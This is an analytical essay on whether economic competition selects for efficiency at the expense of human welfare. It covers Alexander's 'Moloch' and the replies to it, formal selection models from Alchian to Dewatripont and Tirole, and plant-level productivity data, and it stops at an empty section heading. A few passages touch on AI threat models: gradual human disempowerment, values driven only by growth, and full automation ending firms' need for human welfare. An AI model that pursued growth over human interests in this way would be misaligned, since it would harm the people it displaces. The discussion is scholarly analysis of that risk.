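# Does economic competition select for efficiency at the expense of human welfare? The evidence from planned economies, kleptocracies, regulated capitalism and AI

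## The selection argument and what would count as evidence

The selection argument holds that economic competition removes whoever is less efficient, and that it also removes concern for human welfare, because acting on that concern makes a competitor less efficient. A factory owner who pays above the going wage has higher costs than a competitor who doesn't. If buyers look only at price, the generous owner loses customers, and after some years the only owners left are those who never paid extra or have stopped. This can happen even if none of them is greedy. Writers have applied the same reasoning to countries that compete for investment and military power, and more recently to artificial intelligence, where companies race to build systems that may one day do most human work.

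The economic half of the argument is old: Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 that markets retain profitable firms whether or not anybody inside them aims at profit. The half about welfare is more disputed. In steps, the whole runs:

1. Actors of some kind (firms, states, AI systems) differ in efficiency and in how much they spend on human welfare, and the differences last.
2. The less efficient actors shrink, disappear or find fewer imitators.
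3. Concern for human welfare lowers efficiency.
4. So concern for human welfare shrinks, and in the end disappears.

Efficiency means output per unit of input, such as shirts per hour of labour. Selection is a change in a population's make-up that happens because some types grow, survive or get copied more than others. A type's fitness is the rate at which it grows or gets copied in a given environment. Human welfare means how well people's lives go, as seen in survival, health, consumption, free time, freedom and reported life satisfaction. The argument holds only if more efficient types are also fitter, and often they aren't. For example, a firm that wins its contracts by bribing a minister may grow quickly and waste half of what it uses.

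### Alexander and Bostrom

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Meditations on Moloch*. He takes the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for any situation in which people following their own incentives produce a result that all of them dislike. In one of his fourteen cases, rats on a crowded island give up art to spend more time looking for food, and those that keep making art die out. In another, a garment maker who would like to pay a living wage cannot, because cheaper rivals would take his customers. In a third, known as a race to the bottom, local governments cut taxes and rules to attract business. In each case, somebody gives up something of value for a competitive advantage, everybody else has to follow, and they all end up level again but without the thing they gave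 up.

Alexander took one of his examples from his earlier essay against libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700. A farmer who then disconnects his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Disconnecting gains a farmer $299 no matter how many others have already done it. If they all disconnect, the lake's total profit falls from $700,000 a month to zero.

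The farm without a filter has higher fitness, but as such farms spread, the lake yields less and less for the same effort. Selection here reduces efficiency as well as welfare. Alexander's claim is therefore broader than the four steps above, because it covers any trait that helps a competitor win, including traits other than efficiency.

He also asks why the world is not much worse already, and gives four reasons. Resources are plentiful for now. Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable, since starved workers produce little. Firms and politicians compete partly by giving customers, workers and voters what they want. And people coordinate through governments, guilds, religions and friendships. Only coordination seems durable to Alexander, because technology can erode the other three. In his example, an Ethiopian coffee plantation has to pay enough to attract pickers and sell coffee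 good enough for Americans to buy, so it benefits both groups even if its owner cares about neither. But it would stop serving customers if it used a pesticide whose harm they could not detect, and the owner would have no further reason to keep the pickers alive if a robot could pick the coffee more cheaply.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined future minds that can copy and redesign themselves. Those that devote everything to work and reproduction multiply faster than those that devote some of their resources to play, love and conversation. In a second scenario, people hand over one mental function after another to efficient software until a busy, productive society contains nobody who is conscious. Bostrom proposed a single worldwide order with the power to change what evolution rewards, because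 any region that restrained itself alone would lose ground to the rest. Alexander ends with much the same remedy, a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

### The replies

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that the disasters on Alexander's list mostly fail to occur. Most communities get most of their members to pitch in. Employers usually pay more than the minimum wage, local governments keep passing rules that business dislikes, and military budgets take moderate shares of national income. He says in the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, that an argument proves too much if it implies everything should already be terrible. He thinks the prediction fails because the argument assumes perfect competition, which real markets seldom come close to: many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. Even supermarkets,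 which he considers a rough business, have some room to set their own prices. In *Imperfect Competition* (2019), he found identical packs of butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three shops a few blocks apart in New York.

The butter is a nice observation but proves little about welfare, since a shop can spend its margin on anything. Mowshowitz also accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything of value, and concludes that competition must be imperfect because value remains. One could equally conclude that concern for welfare is less of a competitive disadvantage than Alexander supposes. Textbook economics tends to support the second conclusion. Perfect competition drives economic profit to zero, so owners earn no more than they could earn elsewhere. Buyers keep whatever the product is worth to them above its price, and workers keep what their labour will fetch. Wages fall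 to subsistence only if labour becomes extremely plentiful, which Malthus expected because he assumed that people with more income would raise more children. In rich countries, people have instead had fewer children as incomes rose. Brendan Long, a commenter on the butter essay, added that people escaped the early factories through rising output per worker, in economies that became more capitalist along the way.

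Mowshowitz also argues that, whatever the market structure, a system cut to the minimum has no reserves. Its members stop raising children and maintaining roads, and it collapses at the next unexpected shock. Some slack therefore improves fitness over the long run, even if it looks like waste in any given year. But he acknowledges that in a technologically advanced world where little changed any more, shocks would be rarer and the danger from competition greater.

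"Slaying Alexander's Moloch", a post on José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil, relies more on people's ability to cooperate than on markets. Ricón argues that people are not wholly selfish, deal with the same partners repeatedly and, unlike rats or cancer cells, can foresee a trap and agree on a way to avoid it. For the lake, he proposes a contract that binds only if all thousand farmers sign, with a court to fine anyone who disconnects their filter. Each farmer then chooses between signing, worth $700 a month, and not signing, worth nothing. A holdout might demand payment for his signature, but that would only move money to him from the other farmers, and the lake would stay clean. Ricón also cites studies that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, though he grants that there is some evidence of one in employment protection.

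The contract depends on a working court, and the court belongs to a state. Alexander argues that even a country that shields itself from outside competition and runs its economy to serve human interests still faces foreign armies, trade and technology. It must either keep up or spend ever more on shielding itself. Neither essay measures whether pressure from abroad is that strong.

In *Moloch*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) made a smaller objection, though it may matter more than the others, that optimisation does not have to sacrifice everything people value. Under strong pressure an organisation moves to whatever arrangement performs best, and that arrangement may include some concern for welfare. A commenter called Dagon replied that under intense competition, spending any resource on something other than fitness makes losing more likely. Both can be right, because concern for welfare survives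 any amount of competition if it benefits the organisation enough to cover the resources it uses, and otherwise needs outside protection. Much therefore depends on how much of that concern benefits the organisation enough to survive unprotected.

### Three levels of selection

Most of the confusion in these exchanges comes from switching between kinds of competitor. Firms in a market are numerous and fail often, and a bankrupt firm's customers go to its rivals. Firms are also subject to law, so a minimum wage that binds every employer in a country removes the generous employer's disadvantage, at least against domestic rivals.

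Systems competition is the competition among states and economic systems through war, trade, migration, investment and imitation. There are only about two hundred states, they seldom disappear, and no court can compel them the way Ricón's court compels fish farmers. Selection among them should therefore be slower and noisier than selection among firms, and it may reward military strength or a ruler's ability to stay in office more than output per worker. National law protects workers from competition among firms, but competition among states may weaken that law.

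AI systems and the firms that develop them form the newest level. The systems can be copied easily, so a trait that attracts customers can spread far faster than a management practice. But developers choose what to train and what to withdraw, and they can look ahead, much as Ricón's farmers do. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, a note on a paper about AI agents that borrows Alexander's term, therefore goes too far in holding that evolutionary forces apply to such agents exactly as they do to people. Still, if software can do a person's job, copying can make labour as plentiful as the hardware allows, and wages may fall as the Malthusian argument predicts, even though human birth rates no longer have that effect.

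Alexander's critics are less confident about advanced AI. Mowshowitz writes that the defences he describes would not hold against an AI with general abilities beyond the human level, and Ricón leaves both superintelligence and copyable human minds as unsolved cases. The reason, James Miller wrote in a comment on Armstrong's post, is that production depends on human flourishing only until the economy is fully automated. Researchers now call a slow loss of human influence along these lines "gradual disempowerment". In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values are inherently at a disadvantage. He argues that even if engineers could make AI systems do what people want, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" values concerned only with growth.

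### What the test cases could show

Nobody can switch competition off in half the world's countries as an experiment, so the evidence comes from cruder historical comparisons between economic systems, each of which bears on the argument in more than one way. In a command economy, also called a planned economy, the state owns most enterprises and sets output and investment by administrative plan. Loss-making factories need not close, so selection among firms largely stops, but rivalry with other states continues. A kleptocracy is a state whose rulers use their power mainly to take wealth for themselves and their supporters. It can also shelter favoured businesses from competitors. Regulated capitalism keeps the market and adds substantial labour, safety and environmental law, taxation and social insurance.

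| Finding | What it suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An inefficient system lasts | Selection among states is weak, or rewards something other than efficiency | Oil income or a powerful ally may have held rivals off |
| An inefficient system falls | Selection among states is strong | Nationalism or a leader's choices may have brought it down |
| A system treats people badly while sheltered from market competition | Market competition is not the only cause of harm | Poverty or war may explain the harm |
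| Rulers cut consumption to keep up with foreign rivals | Competition between states may be the cause | A foreign threat makes a convenient excuse |
| A country with generous social insurance holds its own in open trade | Concern pays for itself, or coordination protects it | The country may be living on earlier wealth |

People who believe in strong selection should say beforehand how long an inefficient system could last. Otherwise they can count both survival and collapse as confirmation, and the argument cannot be tested. The Soviet Union, for example, lasted 69 years, from 1922 to 1991, which is very long for an inefficient firm but rather short for a state.

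Kleptocracies raise a related difficulty. Alexander suggests that an absolute monarch stands outside competition, an "unincentivized incentivizer" who could in principle do what is good for the country. Ricón replies that monarchs compete with other monarchs. They also face rivals among their own generals and courtiers, and a ruler who spends money on clinics when the army expects it may lose power. A lasting kleptocracy would therefore count against the claim that inefficient states disappear, but it would fit Alexander's broader claim quite well, since competition for office would have driven out concern for the public. The broader claim becomes untestable if any harm can be blamed on a competition identified afterwards, so the competition and its prize have to be specified in advance.

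The premise that actors differ persistently would be doubtful if a firm's productivity this year told us almost nothing about its productivity next year, because selection cannot build on differences that vanish. Evidence against the claim that less efficient actors shrink would include wasteful firms that keep their market share for decades without a subsidy, or badly run states that outlast well-run ones of similar size and position. The claim that concern for human welfare reduces efficiency fails wherever firms or countries that spend more on safety, health or leisure produce as much per unit of input as comparable ones that spend less. Finding fair comparisons is hard because rich firms and countries can afford to spend on both welfare and efficiency.

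Finally, all three premises could be true and the conclusion still false. If standards held or rose as competition got tougher, even though they cost something, that would show that people can change what competition rewards. For AI, the reason for such a result matters as much as the result. Suppose safe factories are as productive as dangerous ones because injured workers produce less. That would be good evidence against the selection argument as long as factories need workers, but an employer using Alexander's coffee-picking robots would have no such reason to look after the pickers.

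## Formal models of what competition selects for

### Alchian, Friedman and their critics

The economic half of the selection argument comes from a dispute in the 1940s over whether firms maximise profit. Economists assumed that they do, but businessmen told interviewers that they set prices by rules of thumb, such as adding a customary markup to cost. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that an economist could predict the make-up of an industry without knowing what its firms were trying to do. He argued that no firm can pick the most profitable action in advance, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. But firms that keep losing money close, which leaves those that take in more than they spend, for whatever reason.

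In his illustration, thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be the next day, because drivers on the other roads will have run out of petrol. The drivers still moving look wise, though they were only lucky. If somebody moved the petrol to another road, drivers stranded there could set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change without any driver changing route.

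In this account, a firm need not be good at what it does to survive, because it only has to do better than its actual competitors. It may also survive for a long time by chance, as Alchian showed with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will still be playing after a thousand years. So we can't infer anything about a company's management from its having lasted a hundred years unless we know how many companies started out.

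Firms also copy one another, and some innovate because they copy imperfectly. But trial and error may stop well short of the best arrangement. Alchian compares a firm using it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which may climb to the top of its own rock and never find the top of the mound.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the much stronger conclusion that natural selection entitles economists to assume that surviving firms behave as if they were maximising. He wrote that a business whose behaviour happens to match a rational maximiser's will prosper and expand, while any other will lose resources. He did not think interviews could refute this assumption, because he considered asking businessmen about their decisions roughly as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

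Economists came to call Friedman's conclusion "the Alchian thesis". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, pointed out that Alchian had rejected it, and the 1950 article supports Kay. In it, Alchian contrasts positive profits with maximum profits throughout, and warns economists that they may be wrong to expect firms to converge on the best possible action. The stronger reading has lasted anyway. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, suggest that bureaucracy and excessive caution may help firms restrain their managers' biases, and take the persistence of such firms as strong evidence that they are efficient. This reasoning is circular unless someone measures efficiency separately, because firms can also survive by luck, as Borel's coin tossers did.

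In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), Edith Penrose objected to Alchian's analogy with biology. She argued that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained, when they make sense as people's deliberate attempts to do something. Firms can also set out to change their surroundings. According to Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the analogy, which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help. Levallois thinks the underlying argument is statistical and owes more to the physics of gases than to biology, because in a gas orderly totals emerge from erratic particles. *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?* (Levallois, 2011) reports that Penrose also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias, of the kind found in social Darwinism.

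The reply to Penrose works for Alchian's purpose, which was prediction, but less well for the selection argument, because firms that lobby for a tariff and voters who change the law help decide which firms are fit.

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter accepted the evolutionary approach and examined what it requires. He argued that firms' habits must last and that profitable firms must use their profits to expand, which some owners don't want to do. Selection also tests habits only under conditions that have occurred. Economists most want predictions for when prices change, but firms that survived because their habits were profitable at the old prices may then do the wrong thing.

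### What later models prove

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested Friedman's claim mathematically and reached the opposite conclusion. A firm in their model holds a stock of capital, which is easiest to picture as cash. Its earnings vary randomly around an average, the owner decides how much to pay out, and the firm fails if the stock reaches zero. Profit means the expected value today of everything the owner and investors will ever take out.

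Cash kept in the firm lowers the risk of failure, but each extra dollar lowers it by less. Beyond some level, b*, a dollar is worth more to the owner paid out than kept in the firm. A profit-maximising owner therefore pays out nothing while the firm's cash is below b*, and pays out any excess over b*. Because cash never rises past b*, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up, so the firm is certain to fail and the expected time until it does is finite.

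An owner who pays out less than the firm earns on average may never fail. Let m be average yearly earnings, w the yearly payout, s the variance of earnings and y the starting cash. If w is below m, the chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s].

A firm starts with $50,000 and earns $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If it pays out $8,000 a year, it has about an 86% chance of never running out of money.

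Dutta and Radner show that investors may still fund such a hoarder, provided some firms are more productive than a firm that can only just attract money. Suppose investors want $1.10 of expected value for each dollar they put in, and a firm could yield $1.30. Its owner can promise them $1.10 and run the firm less than perfectly. If new batches of firms keep arriving, those capable of lasting forever accumulate while the number of maximisers levels off, so after a long time almost no surviving firm is a maximiser.

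Friedman's argument holds only if anyone can copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit. Investors then accept nothing below the best return, so every funded owner has to maximise returns. No factory can be copied this way, but software comes closer, and Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have since modelled selection among AI systems used in production.

The proof concerns the very long run, and a profit-maximising firm could last a long time by any practical standard before it fails. Dutta and Radner also leave out takeovers, which would threaten an owner who holds large cash reserves. The model gives little reason to expect generous employers to survive either. Firms that hoard cash survive because they keep the money, whereas spending on workers' health drains it just as dividends do, unless that spending earns a return.

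When firms have market power, a profit-maximiser can fall behind its rivals more quickly. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm may gain an advantage through "spite", meaning an action that lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profit more. Suppose two firms have no costs and face a price equal to 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4, each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2. That firm then earns 12, a quarter less than before, but its rival earns only 8. Customers are better off because they get 10 units instead of 8, at half the price.

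*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) leaves out chance, and its initial result is closer to Friedman's view. In its main model, each firm has one owner, nobody can borrow, and a firm can buy inputs only with earnings its owner has kept in it. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital shrinks towards zero. Differences in patience can reverse this, because more patient owners reinvest more. If one owner reinvests 98% of revenue and gets back $1.05 per dollar reinvested, their capital grows by 2.9% a period, while the capital of an owner who reinvests 96% and gets back $1.06 grows by only 1.8%.

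Even a market made up entirely of profit maximisers can work badly. Four firms in one of Blume and Easley's examples turn the same input into two goods, x and y:

| Output per unit of input | Good x | Good y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Firm 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Firm 3 wastes input, because giving 90% of a unit to Firm 1 and 10% to Firm 2 yields 0.905 of x and 0.19 of y, more of both goods than Firm 3 makes from the same unit. Another split between Firms 1 and 2 beats Firm 4 in the same way. Yet if buyers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, Firms 3 and 4 survive and Firms 1 and 2 disappear because they expand too much. After a good year, Firm 1 makes so much x that the price collapses and the firm takes a heavy loss. Firm 2 then does the same with y. Firms 3 and 4 make more balanced mixtures,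 which is presumably why the price swings hurt them less.

A merger of Firms 1 and 2 would solve the problem, since a single owner would divide the input sensibly. A lone inventor cannot solve it, because in the simulations an entrepreneur who enters against Firms 3 and 4 with Firm 1's technology loses everything, even when starting with a third of the market's capital.

A capital market helps if investors forecast correctly, because they then fund only the best firms from the first day. In another example, where investors are mistaken, one always puts an eighth of his money into a technology that yields 20% less than an available alternative. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody were rational, so his forecasts are wrong while the first investor is in the market. The second investor takes over the market only if he starts with more than 99.9% of all wealth.

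Blume and Easley chose the numbers in these examples to show what can happen. Finding out how often real markets behave this way takes company data. Friedman's inference from survival to efficiency still fails as a general rule, because whether it holds depends on how firms raise money, how patient their owners are and how sharply prices react to output.

### The arithmetic of selection

Much of this reasoning fits into one line, known in biology as the replicator rule:

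new share = old share × own growth factor ÷ average growth factor

The growth factor is one plus the growth rate, so a firm growing 3% a year has a factor of 1.03. A type gains share if it grows faster than the average and loses share if it grows more slowly, whatever its absolute growth.

Suppose firms that pay for worker safety hold 90% of a market and grow 3% a year, while the rest grow 5%. The average growth factor is 0.9 × 1.03 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 1.032. After a year, the firms that pay for safety have a share of 0.9 × 1.03 ÷ 1.032, or 89.83%, a loss of about 0.17 percentage points.

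Careful firms grow 3% a year and careless firms 5%, so the ratio of careful to careless business, which starts at 9 to 1, shrinks each year by a factor of 1.03/1.05. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln 9 ÷ ln(1.05/1.03), or about 114 years, and the careful firms' share falls to 10% after another 114. So a two-point handicap in growth, which any manager would consider serious, needs more time than most companies last to cut the careful share from 90% to 50%. In those first 114 years, the careful firms grow to about 29 times their original size. If the market as a whole is growing, far more people work in safe factories than before, even as the share of such factories falls.

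The geneticist George Price found a more general form. The selection term of his equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

The covariance is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. If we score careful firms 1 and careless firms 0, and weight each firm by its market share, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.03 − 1.05) = −0.0018. Dividing by 1.032 gives −0.0017, the same 0.17-point fall. Unlike the replicator rule, Price's version handles traits that come in degrees, such as dollars spent on safety per worker.

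If safety instead cuts staff turnover, careful firms save on hiring and training and grow 6% a year. The average factor becomes 1.059, the covariance becomes +0.0009, and the careful firms gain about 0.08 points in the first year. Selection now spreads safety, even though the owners' motives have not changed. It is just as slow in this direction, and careful firms that started with 10% of the market would need about 232 years to reach half.

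Price's full equation has a second term for changes inside firms, including those caused by imitation and law. In the earlier case, where careful firms grow 3% and careless firms 5%, suppose inspectors or good examples convert 2% of the careless business to safe methods each year. The careless group's growth factor drops from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. That is just below the careful firms' 1.03, so safe methods stop losing market share, even though they cost as much as before.

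The covariance also does not depend on why a trait and growth go together. A correlated trait changes because it is linked to the trait that selection rewards. In an early example from Alchian, wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he will not change his workforce. Firms with few workers per machine now have lower costs than the others. Competition rewards low costs, so more of these firms survive, and the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine.

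Concern for welfare can spread in the same way, but how long it lasts depends on why it is linked to growth. Careful firms might grow 6% a year because safety takes two points off their growth but adds three by reducing staff turnover. A firm that dropped safety would then fall back to 5%. Alternatively, safety might not reduce turnover, and careful firms might reach 6% only because they also have better managers, who add three points. A well-managed firm that dropped safety would then grow 8% and overtake the rest. The first year's figures are the same in both cases, so a finding that considerate firms grow faster doesn't show that consideration is the cause.

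### When efficiency serves welfare

Even perfect selection for efficiency would benefit people only if efficient firms produced what people need. The classic reason to expect this is the first welfare theorem. Under three conditions, any competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. First, every buyer and seller takes prices as given because nobody is large enough to move them. Second, there is a market for everything people care about, and traders know what they are trading. Third, people would always like at least a little more of something.

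The proof starts with another arrangement that some people prefer and nobody likes less. Those who prefer it could not have afforded their part of it at market prices, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's part would cost at least what they spent, or they would have used the money left over to buy something better. So the arrangement would cost more than everybody's combined income. But firms have already chosen the most valuable production possible at those prices, and total income equals the value of that production plus whatever people owned to begin with. The arrangement therefore cannot be produced.

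The theorem applies to an economy already in equilibrium and doesn't explain how the economy gets there. In Blume and Easley's cycles, where firms can grow only out of their own earnings, the economy never reaches equilibrium. The theorem's conditions also fail in ordinary ways that matter a good deal for the selection argument.

Unpriced harm is the most familiar problem, and Alexander's polluted lake is an example. Nobody there buys or sells clean water, so other people bear most of the cost of pollution, and a polluter's costs look low only for that reason.

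Competition does similar damage within a sale when buyers can't observe quality. Suppose pure honey costs $8 a jar to produce and is worth $12 to buyers, while honey diluted with syrup costs $5 and is worth $6. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay what the average jar is worth. If half the jars are pure, the price is $9. An honest producer makes $1 a jar and a cheat makes $4, so the cheats grow faster. By the time only a quarter of the jars are pure, the price has dropped to $7.50 and honest producers lose money on every jar. They leave, and only diluted honey remains. The replicator rule predicts this outcome, but it leaves buyers and producers together worse off, because a diluted jar is worth only $1 more than it costs to produce, compared with $4 for a pure jar.

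Unequal purchasing power is a different kind of failure, because the result can be terrible even when the theorem holds in full. Suppose there is one course of a drug. A rich man would pay $500 to get over a cold a day sooner, and a woman who will die without it has $100. In a market, the man gets the drug. This is Pareto optimal, since giving it to her instead would leave him slightly worse off. Under the stricter conditions of the second welfare theorem, a government could reach any Pareto optimal outcome by redistributing wealth first and letting people trade afterwards. But a government has to carry out that redistribution, and until it does, the firms that serve the richest customers may grow the fastest.

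### Free entry and the price of scruples

The owner of a firm with few competitors can give up some profit to do what he thinks is right. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make in an unsafe factory, including a normal return for the owner, and safety adds $1. If the shirt sells for $13, an owner who pays for safety earns $2 a shirt above that return, while one who doesn't earns $3. The first owner can accept the lower profit for as long as he likes.

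The same profit attracts new firms. If anyone can enter with the careless method, firms will keep entering until the price falls to $10. At that price, careless firms just cover their costs and careful ones lose $1 a shirt. Entry removes the margin that paid for safety, even if no entrant intends any harm.

The careful firm can still survive if somebody else covers the extra dollar or if it saves a dollar elsewhere. Buyers may pay $11 for a safe shirt if they can recognise one. Workers may accept lower pay for a safer job, or stay in it longer. Investors may accept a smaller return. A better design or location may also save the firm at least a dollar in a way that rivals can't copy, and Dutta and Radner's more productive firms have this kind of slack. If a law requires every firm to be safe, new firms stop entering when the price falls to $11, and buyers pay the extra dollar.

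*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, tougher competition has no effect on how ethically suppliers behave. Suppliers in the model care about profit and about the good or harm they do. They choose a price and a level of ethics, and buyers may prefer less ethical treatment, as when a patient wants antibiotics that won't help.

Imagine a doctor whose refusal to prescribe puts patients off as much as a $4 rise in her fee would. She minds giving a useless prescription as much as she would mind losing $5. She can refuse, lower her fee by $4 and keep the same patients, and on her own reckoning she is $1 better off for each of them. That is true if she normally clears $40 a patient, and equally true if competitors have brought it down to $10. In symbols, she picks the level of ethics a at which

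αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Here W is the good done per unit sold, α is how much the supplier cares about it, c is the cost per unit, and φ is what buyers would pay to avoid the ethical treatment. A prime marks the effect of a small increase in a. The equation doesn't depend on the number of competitors or how readily buyers switch. When competition is tougher, a supplier loses more customers by acting ethically, but it also earns less profit on each one, and the two effects cancel exactly.

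The proof requires that suppliers' ethical concern be proportional to the quantity they sell, that ethical conduct cost the same per unit at any output, and that prices be free to move. The last condition fails most often. If a regulator fixes the doctor's fee, she cannot offer a discount to make up for her refusal, and leniency becomes her only way to compete. More competition then makes doctors more lenient, and so does a higher fixed fee, because each patient brings in more money. If patients value good conduct instead, more competition and higher fees both improve it.

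Prices also stop falling when they reach cost. If the doctor clears only $3 a patient, a $4 discount loses her $1 on each. She might be willing to accept that, but she would soon run out of money. Non-profit hospitals and schools have much the same problem because they have no profit margin to give up. Dewatripont and Tirole find that as buyers become more willing to switch, suppliers of all kinds converge on the conduct of the least ethical for-profit firm among them. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather protect non-profits from that competition than weaken competition everywhere.

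Their result only partly answers the selection argument, because it concerns what a given supplier chooses, and no supplier in the model grows or shrinks depending on its earnings. The scrupulous doctor gives up $4 a patient that a laxer colleague keeps. If the colleague uses that money to open a second clinic, the market becomes laxer even though no doctor behaves differently. Competition can therefore leave each supplier's conduct unchanged while selection changes the mix of suppliers.

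Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, challenge a different assumption, that buyers can see how each firm behaves. Buyers often know only the reputation of the whole industry. Volkswagen's emissions scandal cast doubt on other car makers too, and a firm that advertises its virtue may only make buyers suspicious. If buyers reward the average conduct of an industry with n firms, each firm gets only 1/n of the reward for its own improvement. In the equation, φ′(a) becomes φ′/n, with φ′ evaluated at the industry's average level of ethics.

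In their worked example, firms make an identical product and buyers care about ethics. If the buyers' concern and the firms' own concern both have a strength of 1, the formula gives an ethical level of 1.41 for a monopolist. The level falls to 1.00 with two firms and 0.69 with ten, and approaches 0.62 as the number of firms grows. That limit reflects only the firms' own concern, which competition doesn't affect. If buyers prefer bad conduct, more competition raises the ethical level, because one of n firms that cuts corners gains only 1/n of the extra business. If buyers care about ethics, labels that let them identify individual firms restore the original result, as long as people believe the labels.

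### When selection harms welfare

Let k be what a scruple costs a firm for each unit it makes. Let b be the part of the benefit that comes back to the firm, through sales, lower wages or lower turnover, and let B be the whole benefit to everybody, the firm included. Among firms that are otherwise alike, selection works against the scruple if b is less than k. Losing it makes people worse off on balance if B is greater than k. Selection therefore does harm when

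b < k < B.

Alexander's lake fits, since a filter costs its owner far more than it saves him and far less than it saves all the farms together. Whether the shirt factory fits depends on what its workers know and whether they can easily find other jobs. Safety costs $1 a shirt. Suppose preventing the injuries is worth $3 a shirt to the workers. If they know the danger and can easily leave, a careless employer has to pay them about $3 more a shirt, and selection favours safety. If they don't know the danger, the careless employer saves $1 a shirt while doing $3 of damage, and its business grows.

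When B is less than k, dropping the scruple is a net gain. If a firm spends $1 a shirt on benefits that its workers value at 40 cents, a competitor that drops them and pays 50 cents more in wages makes both its workers and its customers better off. Critics of competition tend to overlook such cases. But the comparison depends on how B is measured, which defenders of competition tend to overlook. If B is measured by what people would pay, it gives too little weight to the suffering of the poor, so a harm to them can look smaller than the saving that caused it.

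Even when b < k < B, the harm takes time. Firms must differ in lasting ways, and careless firms must reinvest their profits and grow faster than laws or good examples make them careful. Careful owners must also lack a protected profit margin that would let them keep paying for care. Free entry removes that margin. A fine or a duty to compensate the injured raises b by making the firm bear more of the damage it does.

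The size of b can also change without any change in law or in anyone's values. Suppose safety saves a factory $1.50 a shirt in turnover when workers are scarce. If a hundred people queue for every job, the factory can replace an injured worker the same afternoon, and safety may save only 20 cents a shirt. Selection that used to spread safety then works against it, although the injuries are just as bad.

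## Company data: who survives, and what tougher competition does to customers

### Productivity gaps and survival

Competition doesn't remove inefficient firms quickly enough to make the survivors in an industry about equally productive. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveys research on individual factories and reports that, within narrowly defined American industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th with the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. These figures are for total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour, capital and materials don't explain, so they also include the effects of unmeasured differences, such as better machines or more skilled workers.

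The selection argument requires these differences to last, and they do for a while. On average, a plant that is ahead this year keeps 60% to 80% of its lead (measured in logarithms) a year later. If it loses the same fraction every year, half the lead is gone in roughly one and a half to three years. Selection on a plant's productivity therefore has to work much faster than the 114 years in the earlier example of careful and careless firms, or the plants will have changed places before selection has much effect. The true leads probably last longer than this, since a recording error that inflates a plant's measured productivity one year seldom recurs the next.

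More productive plants are also more likely to survive, a finding Syverson calls robust in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have examined. In Spanish company data for 2011 to 2022, D'Costa and Holl (2025) found that firms with productivity near the top of their industry survived more often, but that firms with access to large markets tended to shut down at higher productivity levels than firms elsewhere. This difference between locations narrowed during the COVID-19 crisis.

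### Productivity or profitability?

Most company records give a plant's sales in money but not in tonnes or loaves, so it is easy to mistake high prices for efficiency. Suppose two bakeries each use $100 of inputs. The first bakes 110 loaves and sells them at 95 cents each, for $104.50. The second bakes only 90, but it is the only bakery in its valley and charges $1.20 each, for $108. The first bakery makes more bread from the same inputs but earns less money, so it is more likely to close in a bad year.

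Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from demand by studying American industries whose products hardly vary and whose plants reported quantities as well as sales, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice. Physical productivity is output in physical units, such as tonnes, per unit of input, and revenue productivity is output in dollars per unit of input. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so revenue productivity understates their advantage. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand each affected survival more than revenue figures had suggested, and that demand had the larger effect.

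Markets therefore select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. A firm whose customers have no other supplier can survive whether it wastes its margin or spends it on its workers' health, so we can't learn which it does by counting the firms that survive.

### How much output goes to waste?

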